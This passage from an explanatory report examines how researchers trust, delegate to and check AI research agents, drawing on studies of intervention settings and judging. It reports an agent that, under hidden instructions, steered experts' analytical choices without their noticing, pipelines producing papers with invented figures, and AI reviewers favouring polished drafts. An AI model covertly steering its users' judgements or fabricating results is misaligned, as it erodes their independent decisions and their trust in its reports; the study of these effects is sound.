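- *Resolution* is how much trust changes when capability changes. A researcher who rates their trust at 7 out of 10 for graphs and 6 for statistical models has poor resolution, because a large difference in capability makes almost no difference to their trust.
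- *Specificity* is how closely trust follows a particular function or moment. A researcher who trusts "the agent" as a whole has low functional specificity. One who doesn't reconsider after the agent switches to a different model has low temporal specificity.

People seem to distinguish between tasks, at least when one of them has obvious consequences. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students use an agent called OpenClaw for five everyday tasks. The students trusted the agent least (3.10 out of 5) when it wrote and sent an email to a professor, and this was also the task where they most wanted it to ask before acting (4.65). Checking which version of an assignment to submit had higher stakes, but the students didn't react the same way, perhaps because they could check the agent's answer before using it.

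Some students were unhappy that the agent had acted without first showing them what it would do, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret. A scientist might feel the same if an agent sent a good email to a collaborator without asking. Only one task involved sending anything, so the study can't separate the effect of an action being irreversible from the effect of someone else seeing it. The students also used made-up documents and a test email account, which may have made the risks feel smaller than usual.

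Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system they are using, though they say this needs more research. They describe a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation detected 53.4% of its failures, while low scorers detected 18.7%.

According to earlier research cited in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), people update their beliefs about an AI system's accuracy as they see it succeed and fail, but those beliefs often lag behind its real performance. This lag makes trust hard to calibrate. Models improve every few months, so someone's trust could easily be based on an agent they no longer use.

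None of the recent surveys compared people's trust in their agents with how reliable those agents were, so the surveys can show who trusts agents more but not whose trust is better calibrated.

### Trusting an agent and keeping the work

Trust affects how much people rely on a system but doesn't fully determine it. Lee and See point out that someone may trust a system but lack the time to set it up, or find that doing so takes too much effort. Self-confidence matters too, because people who trust an agent but trust themselves more may still do the job themselves.

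People may also want to do the work themselves. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% of developers said they worked without an agent when they wanted to understand a problem deeply or practise a skill. A doctoral student might fit their first statistical model by hand for the same reason, even if they are sure an agent would get it right.

Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, studied delegation outside software development. They asked 289 US adults with experience of AI about hypothetical tasks in nine areas of life. For the main question, participants supposed that an AI system could do the whole task and rated how much of it they would want the system to do, from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it).

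People wanted to delegate most in travel (2.40 on average) and communication (2.37), and least in mental health and emotional support (1.51). Creative work (1.93), physical health (1.95) and professional work (1.96) also scored fairly low. In 32% of answers about emotional support, people thought AI should do none of the task.

Trust had the strongest link with these preferences. Each extra point of trust on a five-point scale was associated with a desire for about 0.47 points more automation, after adjusting for other factors. People who had already used AI for a task wanted 0.16 points more automation of that task. Each point of worry that automation would make life less exciting or fulfilling was associated with only 0.08 points less desired automation. Privacy concerns made no clear difference after adjusting for the other factors.

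Because people answered all these questions about the same imagined task, a favourable feeling about it could have raised both their trust and their wish to delegate. They also didn't experience the results of delegating. Someone who says they would let an AI book all their travel might change their mind after it books a hotel in the wrong city.

Wheeler and colleagues separate doing the work (execution) from having the final say (authority). One participant, for example, wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before booking one. The authors describe this as a recurring preference, although only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly asked for human review, approval or the final decision. Other participants may have taken that control for granted. For research tasks, people asked for citations and links to sources, which would let them check the agent's work without redoing it.

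### Distrusting an agent and delegating anyway

The opposite combination can also make sense. If checking is cheap, people can use an agent that they don't trust very much. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a formula for the cost of delegating a task:

cost = C_a + C_v + (1 − p) × φ × C_w

Here C_a is the cost of using the AI, C_v is the cost of checking, p is the chance that the AI is right, φ is the chance that the check catches an error, and C_w is the cost of doing the task by hand. The last part of the formula accounts for the work a person has to redo after finding an error.

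In a hypothetical case, two tasks each take a researcher 60 minutes to do by hand and five minutes to explain to an agent, and a thorough check catches every error.

- The first is a graph, which the agent gets right only half the time. Checking it takes 10 minutes. Delegating costs 5 + 10 + 0.5 × 60 = 45 minutes, so it saves a quarter of an hour.
- The second is a statistical analysis, which the agent gets right 90% of the time. Checking it takes 50 minutes. Delegating costs 5 + 50 + 0.1 × 60 = 61 minutes, so it saves nothing.

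A researcher who checks everything should therefore delegate to the worse agent and do the other task by hand. They could spend only five minutes on the analysis by skipping the check, but then one analysis in ten would be wrong without their knowing.

Developers describe similar calculations. Wu and colleagues found that 59% worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier, and 38% did so when guiding and correcting the agent would take more effort than the task. These answers don't prove that people estimate time and effort well, but they do mean that how often a researcher delegates may not reflect how much they trust the agent.

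### Which factors have the best evidence

None of the recent studies randomly assigned people to have more expertise, trust or experience, so most of these factors are only correlated with delegation. In order of the strength of the evidence, from strongest to weakest, they are:

1. **Expertise in the task.** The sample of coding sessions is enormous, and the link with the number of actions per message remains after adjusting for the type of work. It is still only a correlation, and it depends on a model's rating of expertise.
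2. **Trust in the agent.** Decades of work on older automation link trust to reliance, including laboratory studies. For AI agents, the link is a strong correlation, but it comes from hypothetical tasks.
3. **Whether an action is irreversible and visible to others.** This has the best design, because the same people used the same agent on tasks that the researchers chose. But there were only 20 students and one task of this kind, and the study measured how much they wanted to approve the action, not how much they delegated afterwards.
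4. **Experience with agents.** People who have used AI more tend to grant it more freedom, both in coding records and in the survey of everyday tasks. Both are correlations, and people who like delegating may simply use agents more.
5. **Wanting to do the work oneself.** Half of the developers gave this as a reason for working without an agent. The correlation with worry about fulfilment is small.
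6. **The cost of checking.** The theory is clear and developers mention related reasons, but none of these studies measured how long checking took and whether that changed what people delegated.
7. **Habit.** The large differences between developers leave room for it, but nobody has separated it from employers' rules, software settings or the way people answer surveys. There isn't yet even a correlation.

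## Does stepping in improve the research, and when is it worth the time?

The closest thing to a controlled test is an evaluation of *AutoResearchClaw*, the research pipeline with seven settings for human involvement. In May 2026, its developers reported running it once on each of ten machine-learning topics under every setting. Each finished paper received a score from 1 to 10, with 5 or higher counting as acceptance.

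### Seven settings, ten topics

There are four settings besides Full-Auto, Gate-Only and Step-by-Step. Thorough pauses at eight boundaries between phases. CoPilot covers six stages where decisions have large consequences: screening the literature, forming hypotheses, designing the experiment, analysing the results, drafting the paper and the final quality review. Pre-Experiment covers only the first three, and Post-Experiment only the last three.

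| Setting | Interventions | Valid papers | Mean quality | Accepted, as a share of valid papers | Accepted, out of 10 topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | 0 | 8 | 4.03 | 25.0% | 2 |
| Gate-Only | 3 | 10 | 5.03 | 50.0% | 5 |
| CoPilot | 6 | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Thorough | 8 | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 |
| Step-by-Step | 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50.0% | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | 3 | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 |
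| Post-Experiment | 3 | 6 | 5.08 | 50.0% | 3 |

The developers published the acceptance rates as shares of valid papers, which leaves out every run that failed. The last column shows them as shares of all topics started. Post-Experiment and Step-by-Step, for example, both have a published rate of 50%, but one produced three acceptable papers and the other five.

The quality scores have the same problem. If failed runs get the lowest possible score of 1, CoPilot's average falls to 6.0 while Step-by-Step's stays at 5.2, so the gap shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.8.

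CoPilot still did better than the unattended pipeline, producing seven acceptable papers to the pipeline's two. On topics where both finished, CoPilot's papers scored 3.21 points higher on average. Its advantage over Gate-Only and Step-by-Step is much less certain, because with ten topics and one run of each, a difference of seven acceptable papers to five could easily be chance.

### What early and late input repaired

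Early input mostly made experiments feasible. On one topic, human input cut the pipeline's plan from 240 combinations of conditions to 60 and specified suitable statistical tests. But a feasible experiment can still lead to a paper with overstated claims, and Pre-Experiment produced only three acceptable papers.

Late input kept the conclusions in line with the measurements but couldn't replace missing measurements, and only six Post-Experiment runs produced a valid paper. Across all the settings, 13 runs failed, 11 of them when the pipeline blocked a draft for having no usable results. Typical causes were missing software, datasets that wouldn't load, and designs too large for the time available.

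Input in either half alone produced one more acceptable paper than Full-Auto, while input in both halves produced five more. Gate-Only fits this pattern. It produced five acceptable papers with the same number of interventions as input in either half alone, but two came before the experiment and one came after.

In the developers' main example, the pipeline had to find out which version of cross-validation works best for choosing between models when data are scarce. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will do on new data by training it on part of the existing data, testing it on the rest, and repeating this with different splits.

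In a run without human input, the agent compared eight versions and measured a bias of exactly zero for all of them, with no variation. A built-in check flagged the conditions as identical, but the run continued. A second check, for invented numbers, passed the paper because the zeros were real measurements. The paper looked complete but couldn't answer its research question, and it scored 4.0.

In the CoPilot run, a person asked the pipeline to confirm that the versions gave different results, check that the slowest one would fit the time budget, and claim only what the logs supported. The finished paper compared nine versions whose results differed, and it scored 8.0.

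Human input may not explain all of the improvement. In the CoPilot run, the pipeline's AI critics also warned that one version might be too slow and that the design might not detect any differences. The unattended run's hypotheses were accepted without those objections, so part of the improvement could be luck. The unattended run also produced a correct warning but continued without acting on it. A rule that halts the run when every condition gives the same result might have saved the paper without anyone stepping in.

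### Reasons to doubt the size of the gain

The developers scripted the interventions in these experiments, so no researcher stepped in during the runs. Each setting received the same input at the stages it covered. This makes the settings easier to compare, but it leaves out much of what makes intervention difficult, since a human supervisor can get tired, overlook a warning or give bad advice. The cross-validation script also closely matches the failure of the unattended run. If the developers had already seen that failure when they wrote the script, they had an advantage that a real supervisor wouldn't have.

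The Step-by-Step result is puzzling given the scripts. That setting covers every stage, so its runs should have received everything CoPilot's six stages received, plus 17 more inputs, mostly approvals. The developers suggest that the extra approvals added noise, but an approval doesn't change the agent's course, so it's hard to see why approvals would lower the result by two points. CoPilot also pauses when the system is uncertain, which may have helped, or the difference may be mostly chance.

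Those extra pauses might also explain a contradiction in the paper. The table lists six interventions for CoPilot and 23 for Step-by-Step, but the text gives 19 and 29. CoPilot therefore needed about a quarter as many interventions according to the table, but about two-thirds as many according to the text. The text's figures are much weaker evidence that a few well-chosen interventions are enough.

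Another weakness is that the developers don't say who or what scored the finished papers. In the cross-validation example, the scores come from the pipeline's own final quality review, which is one of the six stages where CoPilot adds human input. If all the scores come from that review, the human input could have influenced the scoring as well as the papers.

A larger test by the same developers found a smaller effect. Two AI reviewers scored the code and results for 25 topics, but not full papers. CoPilot scored 0.648 out of 1 and Full-Auto 0.596, an improvement of about 9%. Most of the gain came from the analysis of results (0.523 against 0.442), while the score for running the code barely changed (0.578 against 0.562). Human input may have improved the argument of a paper more than the underlying experiment.

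### Running it again instead

Since runs vary, a researcher could save attention by running the pipeline several times and keeping the best paper. The developers tried this with three unattended runs on each of ten topics. The runs produced at least one paper for every topic, and the best paper for each topic scored 5.62 on average, about halfway between Full-Auto's 4.03 and CoPilot's 7.27.

However, only three of those ten papers reached the acceptance score, one more than with single runs, so a few very high scores must have pulled up the average. Choosing the highest of three scores also exaggerates quality, because the top paper may be the one the judge overrated most.

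Reruns therefore seem to provide some of the improvement that a researcher's attention does, but not most of it. They help when a run fails through bad luck, such as a poor early choice of hypothesis. They help less when the brief is flawed, because every run starts with the same flaw. Two extra attempts cost only $6–30 in model use, at $3–15 per run. A fairer comparison would give both approaches the same budget, counting the researcher's time, and let the attended pipeline try three times as well.

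### Guidance may matter most when a run stalls

Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Agents for Autonomous Research and Human-in-the-Loop Refinement*, found that stepping in helped much less in runs that went well. Their system, PaperClaw, can start from a field of study and produce a finished paper on its own, or let a person revise its proposals and ask for changes along the way. They had Anthropic's Claude score one paper from each mode. Their table gives the unattended paper 6.5 and the guided paper 7.0, although their text describes a tie at 7.0. The scores for soundness and experimental rigour were identical, and the largest difference was in clarity.

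A third paper came from an unattended run that never got past a feasibility check. It had no measured results and scored 3.0. Ye and colleagues conclude that human guidance mainly improves the weakest runs.

This is plausible, because a stalled run can waste a whole project and the fix may take a person two minutes. But the evidence is thin. There was only one paper of each kind, the two were on different topics, and Ye and colleagues don't report what the stalled paper would have scored after someone rescued it.

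The *AutoResearchClaw* results suggest the opposite. CoPilot had as many failed runs as Full-Auto, and its advantage came from the finished papers. The scripts could explain this. A person who notices a missing software package can install it, but a script written in advance can't respond to a problem its author didn't expect.

Ye and colleagues also had Claude score the example papers published by the *AutoResearchClaw* developers, and the papers averaged 4.3. The developers' own test used different papers and a different marking scheme, so the lower score doesn't refute their 7.27, but it does suggest that 7.27 means little outside that test.

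*Dr. Claw* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the only one of these studies with real users, but it is also the least able to isolate the effect of intervention. It describes a workspace that wraps an existing coding agent and records tasks, decisions and results for a person to review. Seven AI researchers who had PhDs or were working towards them compared the workspace with general chatbots and with no AI for developing ideas, running experiments and writing papers.

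Raters who didn't know which tool had produced the work gave Dr. Claw the highest average scores at every stage. The participants also finished faster with it, and all seven preferred the experience to both alternatives at every stage. But they had used the workspace for three weeks beforehand, and they reported the other two conditions from memory. More importantly, the study compares tools and has no condition in which an agent worked alone, so it can't show whether stepping in improved anything.

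A second experiment with Dr. Claw is more informative about which interventions people could avoid. Song and colleagues gave a coding agent the same open-ended instruction with and without the workspace on three medical data tasks, then counted how many of 21 expected elements appeared in the output. The agent included 95% of them with the workspace and 87% without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

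The gain came entirely from limitations sections, subgroup analyses and real citations. A supervisor would often have to ask for these, but here written instructions prompted most of them. The count covers only whether these elements were present, not whether they were correct.

### AI reviewers are more generous than experts

Much of this evidence depends on AI judges. *NORA* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how closely such judges agree with people. NORA, a research agent for geographic data, wrote three papers with some human help. The first used old street-view photographs to measure the first-floor heights of houses in a flood-prone New Jersey town. The second predicted crime rates in Atlanta, and the third mapped hollows in the North Dakota landscape.

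Six human experts gave the papers an average of 6.01 out of 10, while three AI models gave them 7.73. The two groups nearly agreed about the code, at 7.0 and 7.1. They disagreed most about rigour and writing. The experts scored these at 5.2 and 5.7, while the AI models gave both 8.2.

The experts also disagreed. One gave every paper an average above 8, while another gave none more than 5.6. Scores for the street-view paper's rigour ranged from 1 to 8. With six experts and three papers, the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but its pattern makes sense because a model can identify a well-organised paper without detecting the shortcuts a geographer would object to.

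Changing the AI judge can matter almost as much. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), two AI models each reviewed the same five AI-written papers twice. One model's scores averaged 5.4 and the other's averaged 4.1. Each model was fairly consistent across its own reviews, so repeating the review with the same model would not have revealed the disagreement.

AI reviewers have had mixed results judging papers written by people. The one tested in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) favoured accepting 76% of the papers that a leading AI conference had accepted, but also 52% of those the conference had rejected. These figures give a balanced accuracy (the average of the success rates on accepted and rejected papers) of 62%. The AI reviewer in *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reached 69% on the same measure, but human reviewers reached only 66%,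 so they are not a very reliable standard either.

An AI reviewer that does well on human papers may do badly on papers that another AI has revised to please reviewers. *AGON* (Sun, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes a draft that earned high scores from several companies' models, although human readers found its abstract absurd. The abstract opened with "In eight of the nine experiments that we conducted."

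*AutoResearchClaw* reports a more serious version of this problem. Without its check against invented numbers, the system produced five acceptable papers out of ten instead of three, but three of the five contained figures that no experiment had produced.

An AI judge's generosity depends on which quality it is judging, so it can bias a comparison between hands-on and hands-off runs in a way that equal generosity to every paper would not. Suppose one researcher corrects a flawed method and another asks for a clearer introduction. The judge might miss the first improvement and reward the second, so its scores could understate or overstate the value of stepping in.

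*pAI/MSc* (2026), which describes a research system for machine-learning theory, lists what convincing evidence would need, including repeated runs on several kinds of task, a log of human steering, fresh runs of the experiments and expert assessment of the results. None of the comparisons above has all of these.

### Acting, asking or waiting

Even when an intervention would improve the work, it may not be worth the researcher's time. Eric Horvitz set out a way to think about this kind of choice in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), which addresses when software should act on a guess about what its user wants. For example, if an email program guesses from a message that the user wants to schedule a meeting, it could open the calendar, do nothing, or ask.

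Let p be the probability that the user has the goal, and let u be the value of each outcome. The expected values are:

value of acting = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

value of not acting = p × u(don't act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(don't act, no goal)

The program should act when p is above the threshold where acting and not acting have equal value. If an unwanted calendar is very annoying, the threshold is high. Asking is a third option with its own values, and is often best when p is neither very high nor very low.

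The same reasoning applies to a researcher who suspects that an agent has gone wrong. Suppose the researcher could lose the following amounts of time, in minutes.

| | The agent has gone wrong | The agent is fine |
|---|---|---|
| Let it run | 100 | 0 |
| Stop and redirect it | 20 | 20 |
| Look first, then decide | 25 | 5 |

In this example, looking takes five minutes and shows whether the agent has made a mistake. If the chance of a mistake is p, the expected loss is 100p minutes for letting the agent run, 20 minutes for redirecting it, and 5 + 20p minutes for looking first. The researcher should let it run if p is below about 6%, look first if p is between 6% and 75%, and redirect it without looking if p is above 75%.

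Waiting becomes more attractive if the agent can fix its own mistakes. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent that was searching for flights and typed the departure airport into the browser's address bar by mistake. It recognised the problem one step later, and three steps after that it had reopened the airline's website and could resume. Stepping in immediately would have saved a few steps but required a person's attention.

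If half of all wrong turns do no harm because the agent corrects them, the expected loss from letting it run in the example above is only 50p, where p is the chance of a mistake. The researcher should then look only if p is above about 17%.

Estimating p is the difficult part. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026) tested whether software could identify the moments when people thought someone should interrupt a coding agent. A small AI model never raised an alarm. Larger models that read the agent's whole history scored only 0.17 to 0.40 on a scale where 1 means finding every such moment with no false alarms. The study also found that the right moment to step in is hard to define reliably. A researcher shouldn't expect to estimate p precisely, but even a rough estimate can rule out one of the three options.

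### How often to check

Horvitz's reasoning applies when the researcher already suspects a problem, but researchers also have to decide how often to check when they don't. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares this decision to scheduling inspections of railway tracks or drains, where engineers balance the cost of inspections against the cost of finding damage late.

The following simple model is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. It uses four quantities:

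- c is the number of minutes that one check takes.
- λ (lambda) is the number of wrong turns the agent takes per hour.
- w is the number of minutes of extra repair for each hour that a wrong turn goes unnoticed.
- T is the number of hours between checks.

Checking costs c/T minutes per hour of agent work. A wrong turn happens, on average, halfway between two checks, so it goes unnoticed for T/2 hours and adds wT/2 minutes of repair. With λ wrong turns per hour, the total is:

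cost per hour = c/T + λwT/2

The first part falls as T grows and the second part rises. Setting the derivative, −c/T² + λw/2, to zero gives the cheapest interval:

T = √(2c/(λw))

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, the agent takes one wrong turn every five hours (λ = 0.2), and each unnoticed hour adds 25 minutes of repair. The best interval between checks is then √(20/5) = 2 hours.

| Time between checks | Checking, minutes per hour | Repair, minutes per hour | Total |
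|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 20 | 1.25 | 21.25 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 hours | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| 4 hours | 2.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| 8 hours | 1.25 | 20 | 21.25 |

Checking every half hour is exactly as wasteful as checking every eight hours. Smaller errors matter much less. Checking twice or half as often as the ideal is only a quarter more wasteful, which is reassuring because nobody knows λ or w precisely.

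The best interval between checks also changes slowly as agents improve. If an agent takes a quarter as many wrong turns, the interval only doubles, from two hours to four. When a new model makes far fewer mistakes, researchers should check its work less often, but perhaps not as rarely as they would like.

Nights are a problem for this schedule. An eight-hour gap loses 11.25 minutes per hour more than the ideal, or an hour and a half over the night. One solution is to give the agent overnight work whose mistakes are quick to repair. If each unnoticed hour adds only five minutes of repair, the eight-hour gap loses 5.25 minutes per hour.

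Checks can also miss errors. If each check has only a 50% chance of catching an error, the average error goes unnoticed for one extra interval, or 1.5T hours instead of 0.5T. The total time lost becomes 10/T + 7.5T minutes per hour, the best interval falls to about 1.15 hours, and the minimum loss rises to about 17.3 minutes per hour. A researcher who skims should therefore check more often, and will still lose more time than one who checks carefully. Improving the check may take less time, for example by having the agent produce a graph that makes errors obvious.

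### When the model gives bad advice

In the model, repair takes gradually more work the longer an error goes unnoticed, but some mistakes do all their harm at once. If an agent deletes the only copy of the raw data or uses up a rare tissue sample, checking five minutes later is no better than checking five hours later. The researcher has to prevent these actions by requiring approval for them or by making the agent unable to take them.

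It also treats every hour of research as equally important. In the cross-validation example, a few minutes spent on the experimental design decided whether the paper had anything to report, and no amount of attention to the writing could have made up for skipping them. Using a different value of w for each stage partly fixes this. With the other numbers unchanged, the researcher should check every hour if an unnoticed hour of bad design adds 100 minutes of repair, but only every ten hours if an unnoticed hour of bad formatting adds one minute.

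Errors don't occur at a steady rate either. Sun and colleagues describe an agent that submitted a job estimated to take five hours and planned to check it when it was due to finish, but a bug crashed the job after five seconds. They point out that an experienced researcher would have checked after five minutes, because first runs usually fail early. It might therefore make sense to check soon after a run starts, then at increasingly long intervals.

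Sometimes the agent stops when it could have continued. In another case from the same project, it lost a night of computing time waiting for a human decision it didn't need. The model doesn't count an agent's idle time as a loss, so it underestimates the value of a quick check that would have restarted the work.

The most serious problem is an error that every check misses. If each check has a 50% chance of catching an error, two independent checks will probably catch it, but checks often aren't independent. Zhou and colleagues report about a dozen human interventions in their street-view project, including fixes for memory problems and instructions about which software to use. The agent's map still lacked many of the town's buildings, so the agent missed roughly 80 usable photographs and every later statistic came from an incomplete sample.

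More checks of the same kind won't help if the reports don't show the failure. Sun and colleagues found that a robot controller never touched its target in 1,280 simulated attempts, although every attempt reported normal completion. Reading those reports more often would not have revealed the problem, but watching one video might have.

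## Do people who stay involved still make the judgement calls?

A researcher can check an agent's work often, catch every error, and still leave the most important decisions to the agent, because a judgement call may involve no error to catch. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts still make these calls when an agent does the rest of the work. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, 2026) tested that assumption in a randomized trial.

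### A farming cooperative and five coin flips

The 50 participants were practitioners of causal inference, the part of statistics that estimates what effect something had. Each played the lead analyst for Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Greenfields subsidised an advisory service that member farms could choose to join, and its board had to either extend the service to every farm or end it. According to IT之家's Chinese summary, *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), the board wanted a productivity gain of about 3–4%. The data were observational, so the farms that joined might already have been better run.

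Participants worked for about an hour with Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.8) and submitted an estimate, a confidence interval and a recommendation. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) reproduces the five decisions they faced, each with two defensible options.

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Yield relative to operating costs | Crop yield per hectare |
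| How to compare farms | Adjust for differences between farms that joined and farms that didn't | Compare how much each group changed over time |
| Which farms the answer covers | All members | Only the farms that enrolled |
| How to average the farms | Give more weight to farms that produce more | Count every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Discontinue | Roll out |

For each participant and each decision, a coin flip set the agent's "lean", Herdağdelen and colleagues' term for the option it would favour. The agent received its leans in hidden instructions. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), these instructions also told it to stay honest, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly contradicted its lean. No participant suspected that anyone had set the agent's opinions in advance.

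The agent's preference was set by coin flip, so it had nothing to do with the data or the analyst. If the analyst's choices followed the coin, the agent must have influenced them. In ordinary use, an analyst and an agent might choose the same option because they both had the same good reason.

### Most analytical decisions followed the coin

On the first four decisions, participants chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Herdağdelen and colleagues also express this as an effect of 72 percentage points. For example, if 86% of people choose yield per hectare when the agent favours it and 14% choose it when the agent favours the alternative, the difference is 72 points.

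The second figure is more useful, because the 86% includes people who would have chosen that option anyway. If nobody picks an option just to defy the agent, then in about 72 of every 100 decisions, the participant would have chosen the opposite had the coin landed the other way. In the other 28, the participant would have made the same choice regardless, and the agent favoured that choice about half the time, which accounts for the remaining 14 points of the 86%.

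Fifty people is a small sample, and four decisions by one person aren't independent. But even if each person's four decisions carried no more information than one, the margin of error around 86% would be only about 10 points. The effect is also statistically significant (p < 0.001).

KIberblick found that participants who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them. That was 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed (p < 0.001), so people rarely changed their minds unless the agent disagreed. There were probably only a few dozen such disagreements, though, because the agent gave its opinion first on 77% of decisions. Many participants probably had no view of their own by then, so the agent mostly gave people an opinion and only occasionally changed one they already held.

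IT之家 reports that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. This is weak evidence that experience doesn't help, because a sample of 50 could easily miss a moderate difference between more and less experienced analysts.

### How four choices can settle a recommendation

The agent's lean had a much smaller effect on the final recommendation, at 17 points, and it was not statistically significant (p = 0.069). With about 25 people in each randomly assigned group, 17 points is a difference of roughly four people, so the trial is too small to distinguish between no effect and a fairly large one. It is also too small to show whether the lean made people recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, where the effect was 23 points (p = 0.110).

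The analysts may have had less control over their recommendations, the decision that mattered most, than it seems. Predictions based only on which way the four earlier decisions leaned were right for 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. This analysis was exploratory, and with about 50 recommendations the difference is roughly ten correct predictions, but it is plausible that the earlier decisions influenced the recommendations.

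Suppose the advisory service raises crop yield per hectare by 6% and operating costs per hectare by 4%. Yield relative to costs then rises by only 1.9%, because 1.06 / 1.04 ≈ 1.019. The service meets the board's threshold on yield per hectare but not on yield relative to costs. If the agent chose between these measures arbitrarily, its choice would determine the recommendation, even if an analyst read the result carefully and applied the board's rule without help.

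### Why deference is different from overreliance

Researchers who study AI advice usually ask whether people accept wrong recommendations or reject correct ones. Accepting wrong ones is called *overreliance*, and measuring it requires knowing the correct answer.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) studied twenty professionals who used the same agent to complete a data-science test that a large US company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, even though this meant making less progress. In this study, people could avoid mistakes by trusting the agent less.

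In the farming task, choosing yield per hectare wasn't a mistake. The agent's argument was honest and its option was defensible, so better-calibrated trust wouldn't have helped the analyst choose. This is why the trial measures deference rather than overreliance.

It can matter who chooses between two defensible options, because they may not suit a particular client equally well. A cooperative that is short of land might care most about yield per hectare, while one that is short of cash might care more about yield relative to costs. An analyst who stops to consider the choice can ask the board which matters more. Taking the agent's suggestion saves time, and is often reasonable for a single analysis when the analyst has no strong view, but the analyst may then never realise there was anything to ask the board.

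The effect across many projects is more worrying. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent without assigned leans, it chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If 20 teams analysed the Greenfields data with this agent and mostly followed it, they would tend to agree, and readers might mistake this for independent confirmation. The 29 human teams who studied red cards in soccer disagreed, which at least showed readers that the answer depended on the analysts' choices.

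Ordinary review is unlikely to catch this because, as Turner points out, an analysis can look sound while depending on judgement calls that its author barely considered. The author's signature doesn't help much either. It is supposed to show that a qualified person exercised independent judgement, but in this trial a coin flip often determined what that person signed.

### Persuaded, or just going along?

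Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or merely went along. This matters because someone who weighs an argument and accepts it has still made the decision, even if the advice was one-sided, while someone who goes along to get the job done has not.

Some evidence suggests that participants simply went along with the agent. On 39% of decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. Other evidence looks more like persuasion. When participants justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. But participants who had gone along might also have repeated those arguments, because they needed a justification and the agent had already written one.

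Only 15% of participants mentioned the agent in any of their answers. This may be because the question asked them to justify their choices, which they could do without saying where their reasons came from. A scientist might likewise repeat an argument from a textbook without mentioning the textbook. So the low figure doesn't show that the rest failed to notice the agent's influence. Participants remembered most of their decisions accurately, but their answers don't show how they reached them.

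Their feelings about the work don't show whether they made the judgement calls either. About half (52%) rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent's lean every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

Professionals can misjudge what influenced them even when no AI is involved. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and students property listings with manipulated asking prices. The prices swayed both groups' valuations equally. The students admitted the prices had influenced them, while the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

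It may also be hard to separate being persuaded by an AI from just going along with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial view, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were more persuaded. Many saw little point in arguing with something that couldn't change its mind. If analysts behave the same way, they might not bother to object at first and later come to agree. These were casual opinions, though, and a professional with a reputation to protect may argue more.

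Further experiments could help show whether people were convinced by the agent or went along with it for convenience. In one version, the agent could state its preference without giving any reasons. If people still followed it 86% of the time, its arguments weren't the reason. In another, researchers could run the analysis both ways and show participants the best case for the other option after they had finished. Switching would then take no effort, so people who had gone along for convenience should switch more readily than people who had been convinced. Researchers could also give participants a similar problem a few weeks later without an agent, to see whether they still preferred the same methods.

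### Fewer flaws and faster work

The agent also seems to have improved the analyses in other ways. A comparison group of 11 people did the task without AI. IT之家 reports that 55% of that group's analyses had serious flaws in the method or code, compared with 6% of those done with the agent. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 minutes with it.

That is about six flawed analyses out of 11, against three out of 50. A gap this large is unlikely to be chance, but people weren't randomly assigned to work with or without AI. Those who produced the 11 analyses might have been less skilled or less motivated, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap was due to the agent.

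This result is compatible with the finding that people who delegated more of the data-science test produced more invalid solutions. That study compared heavier and lighter delegation among people who all had an agent, while this one compared people with and without an agent. An agent could prevent many coding errors and still lead people who rely on it for everything to produce invalid solutions.

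If the benefit is real, giving up agents would be a bad way to protect human judgement. Analysts would make more of their own judgement calls, but more of their analyses would be broken. Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest changing how the agent gives advice instead, for example by having it ask for the user's view first.

### What might differ in real research

The agent in the trial had instructions to take sides. It influenced people by "making the case for only one option", in the paper's words, and rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other. An agent without such instructions may give more balanced advice, which would reduce deference. It might also make the choice without telling the researcher, who would then have no argument to question.

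The fictional client probably made people more willing to defer. They couldn't ask the board what it cared about, and no real farm would lose its advisers over a bad choice. The participants also knew the methods but were new to the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years of professional experience in analysis. A scientist who has studied the same crop for ten years would presumably have firmer opinions about how to measure its yield, but may be new to the statistical methods and might defer more on those. The study used only one task, with synthetic data, so the 86% shouldn't be taken as a general rate for researchers who work with agents.

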